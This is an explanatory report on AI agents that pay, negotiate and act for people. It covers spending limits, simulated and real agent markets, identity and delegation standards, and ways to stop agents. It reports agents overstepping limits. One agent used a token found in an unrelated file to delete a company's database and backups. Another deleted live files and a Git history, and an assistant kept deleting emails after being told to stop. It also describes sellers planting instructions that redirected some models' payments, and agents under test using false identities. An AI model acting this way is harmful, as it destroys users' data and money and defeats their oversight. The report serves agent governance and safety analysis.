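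Businesses may relax their approvals sooner. Mesta runs a payment network for companies that handles ordinary currencies and stablecoins. The Paypers' *Mesta introduces MCP connectivity for payment infrastructure* describes three phases of agent access to the network. In the first, already available, an agent can prepare a payment over MCP, but a named person must release the money. The second, planned for the last quarter of 2026, adds mandates with spending limits, expiry dates and approval rules. In the third, agents will complete payments themselves within limits a named person has approved. Mesta reports handling more than $2.5 billion in about 40,000 transactions, an average of roughly $62,500. A limit high enough to be useful for payments of that size could let a single mistake cost more than a household spends on shopping in several years.

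Approving very small payments one by one was never practical. a16z crypto mentions a marketplace for agents where fees are as low as $0.003. At that price, an agent could make 333 payments with a dollar, and if each approval took five seconds, the owner would need about 28 minutes to approve them all. Anyone who uses x402 for such purchases has to authorise a budget from the start, so they can't first learn how the agent behaves by approving individual payments.

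Unlike approvals, limits do not depend on the owner's attention. They also contain the damage from a fault Munday describes, in which an agent retries a payment in unexpected ways and sends far too many requests.

But a cap for each user does not limit total spending across users. If a million people each let their agents spend $200 a month, a faulty new model could misspend $200 million in a month without exceeding anyone's limit. Card networks and banks might notice the same odd purchases on many accounts and decline further ones, and customers could dispute some of the charges. With stablecoins, a large facilitator or Circle might notice, but neither could recover money that had already reached sellers.

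Lowering every limit when the model changes would reduce the total, as it would for the workshop. As The Paypers describes them, neither OpenAI's plan nor Mesta's ties a limit to the model that was running when the customer set it.

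## Markets in which agents trade with agents

A spending limit caps what the workshop's agent can lose, but it does not help the agent judge whether a price is good. If the timber merchant also has an agent, the two models can agree on a price and complete a sale while both owners are asleep. How well the workshop does then depends partly on which model the merchant uses.

### How two agents make a deal

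The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets an agent hand work to one that another company built. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains the stable version, which dates from March 2026. Suppose the workshop's agent wants 40 oak boards from a merchant it has never used:

1. The workshop's agent fetches the merchant's agent card, a file at a fixed address on the merchant's website. The card lists the agent's skills and explains how to connect and sign in.
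2. It sends a message asking for 40 boards by Friday. The merchant's agent opens a task, a numbered record with a current state such as "working".
3. If the merchant's agent needs to know the grade of oak, it changes the state to "input required". The two agents exchange messages until they agree or one refuses.
4. The merchant's agent returns an order confirmation and marks the task as completed.

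The protocol consists of cards, tasks, messages and results, and has no format for an offer or a price. Agents haggle in ordinary sentences and pay through another protocol, such as AP2 or x402.

Under A2A, neither agent sees the other's model, tools, memory or plans. The merchant could therefore switch its agent to a much stronger model between two orders, and nothing in the exchange would reveal it. The workshop's agent can cancel a task while it is under way, but trying to cancel a completed task returns an error, so the workshop has to seek a refund some other way.

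### How much of this happens

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) claimed that the protocol was in production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The foundation, which hosted the project at the time, did not say how many tasks or deals the protocol had handled, and some of the 150 supporters may have done little more than endorse the standard.

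For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) requested a card from every web host in a large catalogue of companies' software interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 providers had one, or about 0.3%. He judged only ten of these cards fully valid. The true number may be higher, because he marked cards down for using a field that Ghumare describes as part of version 1.0. Several of the valid cards led to MCP servers, so their owners were advertising tools rather than offering to deal with other agents. The survey would also have missed any cards that companies gave directly to their partners.

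Payment records show little bargaining. Ling and colleagues found little genuine spending over the x402 protocol, and sellers usually charged a fixed price per request. Only 259 of roughly 25,000 listings offered the protocol's variable-price option, and 185 of those came from one address that had never settled a payment. When they contacted the 910 advertised hosts, 474 still returned a payment request. Growth in payments came from a shrinking group of payers who each paid more often.

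There is little sign so far that agents negotiate many real purchases with each other, so the best evidence about how such markets would behave comes from experiments.

### A simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets for Mexican food and for contractors, and gave each invented customer and business its own agent. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

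They scored the agents by how much customers gained. An order was worth twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, but only if it included every item and the business had every feature the customer asked for. If a meal costs $12 on average, an agent that buys the right one for $10 gains its customer $24 − $10 = $14. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating its customer wanted loses its customer $10.

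When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest suitable menu without checking for features such as outdoor seating.

Giving the agents more options made their choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found.

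The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, in its least biased result, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This costs a customer little if the offers are similar. But a business selling to such agents gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

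Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or made up reviews. Others planted instructions for the customer's agent, in one case saying that a rival had an E. coli outbreak and that the FBI was investigating the other rivals. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions.

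These models are more than a year old, but cheap models still have the weakness. In the 2026 purchasing tests described earlier, GPT-6 Luna failed almost all the tasks built around sellers' traps.

### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade things people owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person got $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on Slack for a week and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to swap the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic says it would not recommend deploying agents that close deals without consulting anyone.

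Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees did not know until the end that the agents' models differed.

People with Opus agents each completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one market, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

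The employees did not seem to notice a difference between the two models' deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

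### What a stronger newcomer gains

If an agent bought and resold goods in this market, an Opus agent would make about $5.13 more per item than a Haiku agent, based on Anthropic's averages. That difference is roughly a quarter of the average price. It hardly matters to someone selling an old bike, but it could matter a lot to a company whose agent trades thousands of items a day.

The figure would probably not hold at that scale. The traders were colleagues with little reason to exploit each other, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have both picked better opportunities and bargained better. The two models also belonged to the same generation, so the test measured the effect of an existing gap in ability and is only weak evidence of the effect a successor would have.

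A stronger model that deliberates for longer may reply later, and so lose sales to a quicker, weaker rival in a market where buyers take the first offer. It would gain most from weaknesses that take skill to exploit, such as poor bargaining and trust in false claims.

In these markets, a stronger agent can use the weaker agents as well as the infrastructure built for them. It can get money by persuading or tricking a weaker agent that already has permission to pay, without having to persuade or trick a person. A public directory of agents would help it find thousands of them. This advantage would disappear if everyone upgraded at once, but companies release models at different times and many customers choose cheaper ones.

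### Losses that outrun people

Share trading had fast automated markets before shopping did. On 6 May 2010, American futures and share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what became known as the flash crash. American regulators traced it to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader's algorithm each minute sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

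This rule creates a feedback loop. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If trading programs then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the algorithm sells 18,000, even though nobody wants to hold more contracts.

By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm kept selling into a rising market until 2:51. The pause therefore worked by giving buyers time to return, even though the original seller continued.

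Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, had no such pause. On 1 August 2012 its order router, which contained discontinued code, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that the firm lost over $460 million.

The loss before someone interrupts a fault depends on how fast money is going and how long it goes on:

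*L* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*ₛ)

Here *r* is the rate of loss, *t*ₙ is the time people take to notice it, and *t*ₛ is the time they take to stop it. Knight lost $460 million in 2,700 seconds, or about $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping ten minutes sooner would have saved about $100 million. The rate is only an average, because the loss came from more than $6 billion of unwanted positions whose value moved with the market.

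Knight Capital could have noticed the fault and stopped the orders much sooner. Investment Executive reports that the firm failed to act on automated email alerts sent before the market opened. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault, because the firm's risk monitor was not connected to the system that sent them.

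The same formula applies to shopping agents. If a faulty model makes 10,000 agents waste $20 a minute each, together they waste about $3,300 a second.

| Case | Time until the losses stop | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| Faulty agents, quick response | 45 minutes | $9 million |
| Faulty agents, response the next day | 24 hours | $288 million |
| Faulty agents with a $200 limit each | 10 minutes, when the limits run out | $2 million |

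The faulty agents lose money about 50 times more slowly than Knight did, but a day's delay in responding offsets most of that difference. The $200 limits reduce the loss even more than a quick response does.

### Where the parallel fails

Shopping is safer than share trading in several ways. A model takes seconds or minutes to make each purchase, shops run out of stock, and a merchant can cancel an order before shipping it. Knight's router could buy and sell 397 million shares because somebody was always ready to trade. A model can also detect an absurd price, whereas the 2010 algorithm was designed to ignore price.

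Agents that buy data, computing power or cryptocurrency are closer to Knight's case, because the seller delivers at once. Their faults could also be harder to notice and stop. Knight's staff controlled the router and could eventually turn it off, but a fault in a popular model could affect agents belonging to thousands of people, each of whom sees only a small loss. Everyone could see the price of an E-Mini contract falling, whereas agents that bargain privately over different goods may leave no public price that would reveal a problem.

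### Keeping the agents' economy partly sealed

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the flash crash as a warning about markets for agents. They define a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other, and they ask how permeable its boundary should be, meaning how easily events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else, which in practice would mean agents taking part in the existing economy.

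They would leave the agent economy partly open, because one that could not affect anything outside would be useless. They suggest a separate currency for agents as one option. In their example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which it can spend on something its owner cares about more. Regulators would supervise the exchange of agent currency for ordinary money, so a crash inside the market would reach people's savings more slowly.

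The exchange point would also slow down a stronger newcomer. If the market let people convert at most $100,000 a day into dollars, an agent that won all the agent currency in its first hour could take out only $100,000 before someone reviewed what had happened. But the same cap would limit honest sellers who wanted dollars to a combined 5,000 sales of $20 a day. If agents could buy real goods such as timber with the currency, a newcomer could avoid the cap by taking out its winnings as goods. Markets for data and computing power would be easier to isolate from the outside economy than markets for groceries, although a dangerous agent might want computing power too.

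The harder problem is getting companies to join a sealed market. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is, so sealing it requires many companies to agree. Each would lose customers who prefer to pay in ordinary money. The companies would also give up a working system, since agents already pay for services in USDC, which people can exchange for dollars. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the right degree of permeability may differ by sector, with high-risk sectors testing agents in a sealed market first. That seems more achievable than sealing the whole economy, but regulators would have to repeat the test for each new model.

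### Limits and pauses without an exchange

Finance offers two less ambitious remedies, one of which is the pre-trade limit. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the American market access rule of 2010 requires brokers that connect to the markets to have controls that catch erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The SEC (2013) enforced the rule for the first time against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million.

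This remedy doesn't need an exchange, because the duty falls on the firm that provides access. For agents, that would be the card issuer, the wallet provider or the company that runs the agent. OpenAI or Meta could check the total spending of all its users' agents as well as each user's limit, and automatically block payments when the total jumped. The check has to be able to block payments itself, as Knight's unconnected monitor shows. Agents that hold the keys to their own stablecoin wallets would mostly escape such checks.

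The other remedy is the trading halt. The official report on the flash crash, reproduced in part by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), concluded that a pause gives people time to rethink and lets algorithms reset. Someone has to be able to impose the halt. To help identify who could, Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority.

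A company can pause its own agents, and the operator of a shared marketplace can pause the agents trading there. Microsoft's researchers could do this in their simulation because every search, message and payment went through one server. When two companies' agents find each other through A2A cards, nobody can pause both. A card network or a large payment facilitator could block some payments, but the agents could switch to other ways of paying.

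According to Misunderstood Finance, while the E-Mini was recovering from the 2010 flash crash, a separate shortage of buyers was spreading through individual shares. The Chicago exchange later called for other markets to adopt trading pauses like its own.

A halt also needs a trigger. An exchange can watch the price of one contract, but a marketplace that sells both oak boards and second-hand bikes has no single price to watch. It could watch for a jump in refund requests, or for many agents placing the same odd order. If the cause were a new model, though, the marketplace might not be able to tell which agents to pause, because A2A does not reveal which model an agent uses. The companies running the agents would know, but they would have to be willing to tell the marketplace.

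## Tracing an agent's actions to a responsible party

A marketplace that wants to pause faulty agents has to know whose agents they are, and a merchant with a disputed order has to know whose agent placed it. Suppose the furniture workshop's agent orders 40 oak boards of the wrong thickness, and the timber merchant cuts them before anyone notices. The merchant may want to know four things about the buyer, which people often treat as one thing called "identity".

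| Question | Answer for the timber order | What is meant to supply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | The operator's ordering agent, running model B | Agent ID, certificates |
| Which running copy? | The copy that works for the workshop, not those that serve the operator's other customers | Agent ID |
| On whose behalf? | The workshop's owner | Identity binding, delegation credential |
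| Within what limits? | Timber from two suppliers, up to $1,000 a week | Delegation credential |

A merchant's remedies for an agent's mistake depend on what it knows about the agent. If it knows only which company operates the agent, it can block all of that company's customers or none of them. If it knows only the owner's name, it can send a bill, but it can't tell whether the mistake came from a new model that is placing bad orders for other customers too.

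### Identity binding, certificates and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity, such as that of a person or a company, and then linking it to an agent or its actions. Car registration works in a similar way. An agent is not a legal entity, so the link lets courts and regulators deal with it through a party they already recognise.

Binding an agent to a responsible party makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. But the link doesn't show how the agent behaves, and it may lead to several parties, such as the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their company.

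Certificates contain claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without asking, or how it handles sensitive information. Chan and colleagues also suggest certifying capability, because a strong agent may be able to hijack a weak one. The workshop could then tell its agent to bargain only with agents no stronger than itself, which would help with the mismatches Anthropic found in its office market.

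Such a certificate would be hard to keep accurate. Developers and users can improve an agent after its model is trained, so a certifier would probably have to study logs of what the agent does. There is no established way to do that while preserving privacy. Chan and colleagues do not settle when a certificate should expire or how a merchant can confirm that it belongs to the agent presenting it.

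An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, similar to the number an operating system gives each running program. It can also carry certificates and point to the person or company behind the agent. Existing identifiers are poorly suited to tracing agents. A login token works at only one service, so it cannot show that the same agent caused trouble at two shops. Several users may share an internet address. An agent ID by itself shows only that this is the same copy as before, and any information attached to it is only as reliable as whoever supplied it.

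### A delegation credential for the workshop

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, including Chan, 2025) proposes a way to answer all four questions together. It builds on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, and OAuth 2.0, which lets one service use another with a person's permission.

The scheme uses three tokens, which are small signed records. The ID token represents the user, as in an ordinary login. The agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs the delegation token, which links the other two and lists what the agent may do.

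To set this up, the workshop's owner would log in with an identity provider, register the agent there and sign a delegation token. The company that supplies the agent could handle the registration in the background. A token for the workshop might contain the information below. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and the code changes if anyone alters the record.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
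| User | Hash of the owner's ID token |
| Agent | Hash of the agent-ID token, which names the operator, copy 0417 and model A |
| Task | Restock timber |
| Scope | Place orders with two named suppliers, up to $1,000 a week |
| Expiry | 30 June 2026, 18:00 |
| Cancellation | A web address where suppliers can check whether the owner has withdrawn permission |
| Signature | Made with the owner's key |

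When an order arrives, the timber merchant checks the owner's signature, confirms the two linked tokens with the identity provider, checks the expiry time and the cancellation address, and compares the order with the scope. If everything matches, the merchant has good evidence that the owner authorised this agent to place orders of this kind. But the order for boards of the wrong thickness passes every check, and so would an order that a malicious web page had tricked the agent into placing, as long as it stayed within the limits.

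Suppliers also can't reliably enforce the weekly limit on their own. If the agent spends $700 with each of two suppliers in the same week, it exceeds the $1,000 limit, but neither supplier sees more than $700. Someone who sees all the payments, such as a card issuer, has to add them up, which is one reason to put limits in payment mandates as well.

South and colleagues recommend writing limits as lists of resources, such as named suppliers or databases, because ordinary software can enforce them. No program can reliably check an instruction to "order sensible amounts". They suggest having a language model turn the owner's plain instructions into such a list for the owner to review. The owner might miss an error in the translation.

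The hash could also help keep a new model from inheriting the old model's permission, although South and colleagues do not make this argument. If the agent-ID token names the model, replacing model A with model B requires a new token with a different hash. The owner's delegation token no longer matches it, so the owner has to sign again. This works only if the operator lists the model and updates the record honestly. If the token names only the operator and the copy, model B can use the owner's permission until 30 June.

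A signed delegation would also give courts better evidence. Under American agency law, a business can be bound by what its representative does if outsiders reasonably believe the representative has authority. It is uncertain how this will apply to AI agents, but with a signed token, courts would have to guess less about how an agent's authority appeared to outsiders. Companies are already held responsible for some of what their software does. Air Canada, for example, lost a case in which it argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer.

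### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already uses, is simpler. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by employees of Cloudflare and Google. An operator publishes a list of public keys at a web address. Each request from its agent includes that address, a signature, the signature's validity period and a list of the parts of the request that are signed. The shop fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then admit, slow down or block all requests signed under that address. OpenAI advises merchants to set up their firewalls to recognise these signatures, according to The Paypers.

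A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user intended. If a hidden instruction hijacks the workshop's agent, the operator's software will sign the resulting requests like any others.

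At a minimum, the signature covers only the name of the shop's website and the address of the keys, not the page or the contents of the order. Anyone who captured such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Operators can extend the signature to cover the page and the contents. A merchant that wants proof that an order was for 40 boards, not 400, would have to require this.

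The shop recognises the agent by the web address, so an operator can change its keys and keep its reputation. Meunier and Major call this "continuity of bot trust", and it is one of the draft's two aims. It helps honest operators, but it also lets an operator replace model A with model B and keep the trust built up with model A. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that an operator wants to tell apart, but it does not treat a new model as a new agent.

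Shops learn nothing from a missing signature, because the visitor could be a person, an old program or an agent whose operator never adopted the standard. The signatures therefore help a shop admit agents it knows, but not find the ones it would rather keep out.

### Adoption and standards

In the AI Agent Index, only seven of 30 agents published stable identifiers, and only one signed its requests. The index covers prominent products, so it probably overstates how common identification was among all agents. It is also about a year old, and OpenAI's request to merchants suggests that signing has become more important since.

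The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists 30 April 2026 as the target date for sending the main specifications to the body that approves standards. On 1 September, Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft. Companies can already use it, but the details may change.

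Even a finished standard would leave gaps. The group's IETF charter limits the work to websites that mainly serve people. It excludes authenticating the user, and it also excludes software interfaces and exchanges between agents, so an agent that uses a shop's MCP server or bargains over A2A would need another way to identify itself.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, works on the user's side of the problem. Its paper on identity for agents argues that an agent should identify both itself and the user it acts for, rather than log in as the user. South and colleagues propose roughly the same thing, but South also wrote the foundation's paper, so the two proposals are not independent.

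NIST, the US federal standards agency, began an agent standards initiative in 2026. Its cybersecurity centre is examining how established identification and authorisation methods could apply to agents, a step that comes before writing rules. China has gone further towards a central system. Its internet regulator's 2026 guide calls for a platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities, and a standards committee is drafting a national code for identifying agents.

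Europe may be the first place to get a stronger link between agents and real people. By November 2027, banks there must let customers use the European Union's digital identity wallet to prove who they are for a payment. But the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group with an interest in such credentials, points out that the wallet assumes a person is present to approve each payment. A user can't authorise an agent through the wallet to spend, say, €50 on groceries this week.

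### Private computers, stolen keys and sub-agents

An operator such as OpenAI can vouch for the model its agents run. Nobody can do this when a person downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the model itself, and runs an agent at home. As South and colleagues say, delegation can still work for self-hosted agents, because the identity provider can confirm who the user is and that the user signed the delegation. But the user controls the keys behind the agent-ID token and can write any model's name in it.

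Web Bot Auth is weaker here because anyone with a web address can publish keys, abandon them after complaints and start again at another address. A shop that wanted to hold somebody responsible would have to require a verified person behind the agent, which has the drawbacks of know-your-customer checks described earlier.

*Attestation* is one possible way to establish which software an agent is running. The agent presents evidence, usually produced by the computer's hardware or a cloud provider. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would let services refuse agents whose evidence is missing or fails the check. This would suit a bank that deals with a few large operators, but an online shop would turn away many harmless people who run their own agents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents under test had used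 false identities, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own description of itself.

Meunier and Major's draft has no way to revoke a stolen key, so even a careful operator can only take it off the published list and wait for shops to fetch the new version. In the draft's example, shops may keep a copy of the list for 24 hours. If the operator removes a stolen key at noon, a shop that fetched the list at 11:59 a.m. could accept the thief's requests until 11:59 a.m. the next day. Under the draft's rules, shops also keep their copy if the list is unreachable, so that a technical fault does not cut off every legitimate agent. A thief who could keep the list offline might be able to use the key for longer.

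A stolen operator key may expose millions of customers, whereas a stolen delegation token exposes one customer, up to that customer's limits. Services can also check delegations more often. MCP-I, an extension of MCP described by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, checks whether an agent still has permission each time it acts and produces a signed receipt. A cancelled permission would then stop working almost immediately, but every action would depend on the checking service being available.

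Tracing becomes harder when an agent passes work to others. The workshop's agent might ask a sub-agent to find cheaper oak, and the sub-agent might hire another company's freight agent. The linked sub-agent IDs described earlier are one remedy. Under the OIDC-A proposal, the token lists every hand-off, and the server that issues it checks that whoever delegates has the authority being passed on.

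South and colleagues describe how an agent at one company could pass its limits to an agent at another. For example, a project manager's agent sends an accounting agent its limits along with a request for data. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it, which leaves a record. But if the first agent gives the approval and has misunderstood the user, it could approve an interpretation that repeats its mistake.

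Web Bot Auth cannot yet express delegation from one agent to another. Two agents can sign the same request, and one can include the other's signature in what it signs. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent had authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a later specification.

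Long chains also make incomplete records more likely and can multiply spending limits. If each hand-off had a 95% chance of leaving a complete record, and the hand-offs were independent, a chain of ten would be complete about 60% of the time. Now suppose the workshop's agent, with its $1,000 a week, creates ten sub-agents and gives each a limit of $1,000. No sub-agent has more authority than the agent that created it, so each token passes the check, but together they can spend $10,000. Preventing this requires dividing the budget among the sub-agents or having one party count all the spending.

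A stronger successor would probably make both problems worse because it could manage more sub-agents at once. Many of them might exist for only a few seconds, leaving little time to issue and check separate credentials for each.

### The privacy objection

If every agent needed an ID that led to its user, a whistleblower could not safely use one to contact a newspaper, and somebody hiding from a violent former partner might be easier to find. Chan and colleagues add that people may be slower to express unusual ideas when they lose their anonymity. Attackers could also exploit stored records. If a log showed which websites a wealthy person's agent visited most, an attacker could plant instructions for the agent on those sites.

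The login approach also gives a lot of information to a few companies. South and colleagues warn that identity providers such as Google could follow an agent from service to service and build a profile of its user.

Chan and colleagues' main answer is that an identity can be linked to an agent without being published. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only to authorised parties, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators. The timber merchant would see that a verified person was responsible for the order and could ask for the name if the bill went unpaid. This would keep the name from merchants who don't need it, but would not protect it from a breach at the intermediary or a government that demands its records. Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask for a name and on what grounds. They also accept that identity binding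 will be inappropriate for some uses of agents.

Other approaches reduce the data collected. With W3C Verifiable Credentials, a standard for signed claims, a user can prove one fact, such as being an adult, and withhold the rest. An identity provider can give the same agent a different pseudonym at each shop so that shops cannot compare records. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual and recommend that keys represent a company or a role instead.

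*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes furthest in keeping senders anonymous. It describes a system that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted automated visitors, and limit how often they visit, without linking a request to a particular sender. The working group is considering the idea seriously. Its July meeting agenda (IETF, 2026) gave the proposal 40 minutes, the same as the signature draft. The system would protect websites from overload and abuse, but a merchant with 40 useless boards would still not know whom to ask for payment.

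Anonymity also makes it harder to spot repeated misbehavior. If an agent uses a different pseudonym at each shop, no shop can tell that it has misbehaved elsewhere. But to spot a fault in a new model, shops need to know which model the agents run, and this reveals little about any user. An operator could include the model's name in every request and leave the customer's name with an intermediary. Shops could then notice that agents running the new model had begun to place odd orders, without learning who owned them.

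Neither Web Bot Auth nor the current version of MCP requires operators to name the model, and adding that requirement could help dishonest sellers. In the purchasing tests described earlier, some models fell for nearly every dishonest seller's trap and others for none, so a seller who could see the model's name would know which customers to cheat. Operators could avoid this by giving the name only to card networks, large marketplaces and regulators, who could look for faults across many shops, but small merchants would then have to rely on those organizations for warnings.

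## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Once a card network has traced a run of bad orders to one agent, somebody has to stop the agent and repair the damage. If the furniture workshop's agent starts ordering the wrong oak on a Saturday night, someone could interrupt it in five places. The speeds below are estimates based on how each switch works, not measurements.

| Where | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What continues regardless |
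|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user, or the company that runs the agent | Within seconds, once somebody notices | Jobs the agent has started on other computers, and work it has passed to other agents |
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | Within seconds, once it decides to act | Scripts the agent has already written, and harnesses that can switch to another model |
| Credential | Whoever issued it, such as a bank or identity provider | Between the next action and the expiry date, depending on how often services check | Anything the agent can reach with other credentials |
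| Service | The shop, bank or cloud provider | At the next request | The agent's work everywhere else |
| Network | Whoever runs the network or the computer | At once | Changes to local files, and copies of the agent on other networks |

The harness is the most direct place to stop an agent. Ending the agent's program doesn't depend on the model, whereas a typed command to stop is one more instruction that the model may fail to follow. The 24tv.ua article *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that in February 2026 the Meta safety researcher Summer Yue connected an assistant called OpenClaw to her Gmail account. It had behaved well on a test account, but it deleted and archived hundreds of her emails despite her commands to stop.

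A user can still end the program too late to prevent damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up after his agents. Anthropic's software judged the work risky and moved it to Claude Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8, without stopping it. While testing that the script would refuse to delete his home directory, Opus 4.8 used the same variable name for the test and the cleanup afterwards, and the cleanup deleted the directory before Guillemot stopped it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger original model might have noticed the mistake.

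### Credentials that last an hour or a year

Suppose the workshop's owner withdraws the agent's permission at 11 p.m. one night in June. If suppliers check for cancellations at every order, the credential stops working at the next order, whatever its lifetime. If they check only the expiry date, a one-hour credential issued at 10:30 works until 11:30, and a one-year credential issued in January works until the following January. An agent acting once a second could take another 1,800 actions with the one-hour credential and more than 15 million with the one-year credential.

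An agent with a one-hour credential has to keep renewing it, so its operator can stop it everywhere within an hour by refusing to renew. Silent renewal, described earlier, removes this advantage if nobody intervenes. With lifetimes this short, a fault in the renewal system would also stop every honest agent within an hour.

A short lifetime helps most with credentials that people have forgotten. One of these was behind the best-documented deletion of 2026.

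### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 do routine work in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. When a credential did not match, the agent deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway instead of asking for help, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the company's live database.

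According to bubbles.town's summary of Crane's account, the agent had found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete live storage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so one call deleted both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

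No person could have used any of the five switches in nine seconds. A one-hour token would probably have expired before the agent found it, and a token limited to web domains would not have given the agent the access it needed, even if the token were new.

The rollback was more successful. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Within days Railway had restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which suggests that the delay had not covered the agent's call.

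A backup is little use if the agent can delete it too. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The copies contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to other locations, and these pointed to the live files. While clearing out the copies, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also deleted the contents of the Git repository, whose version history could have restored them. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

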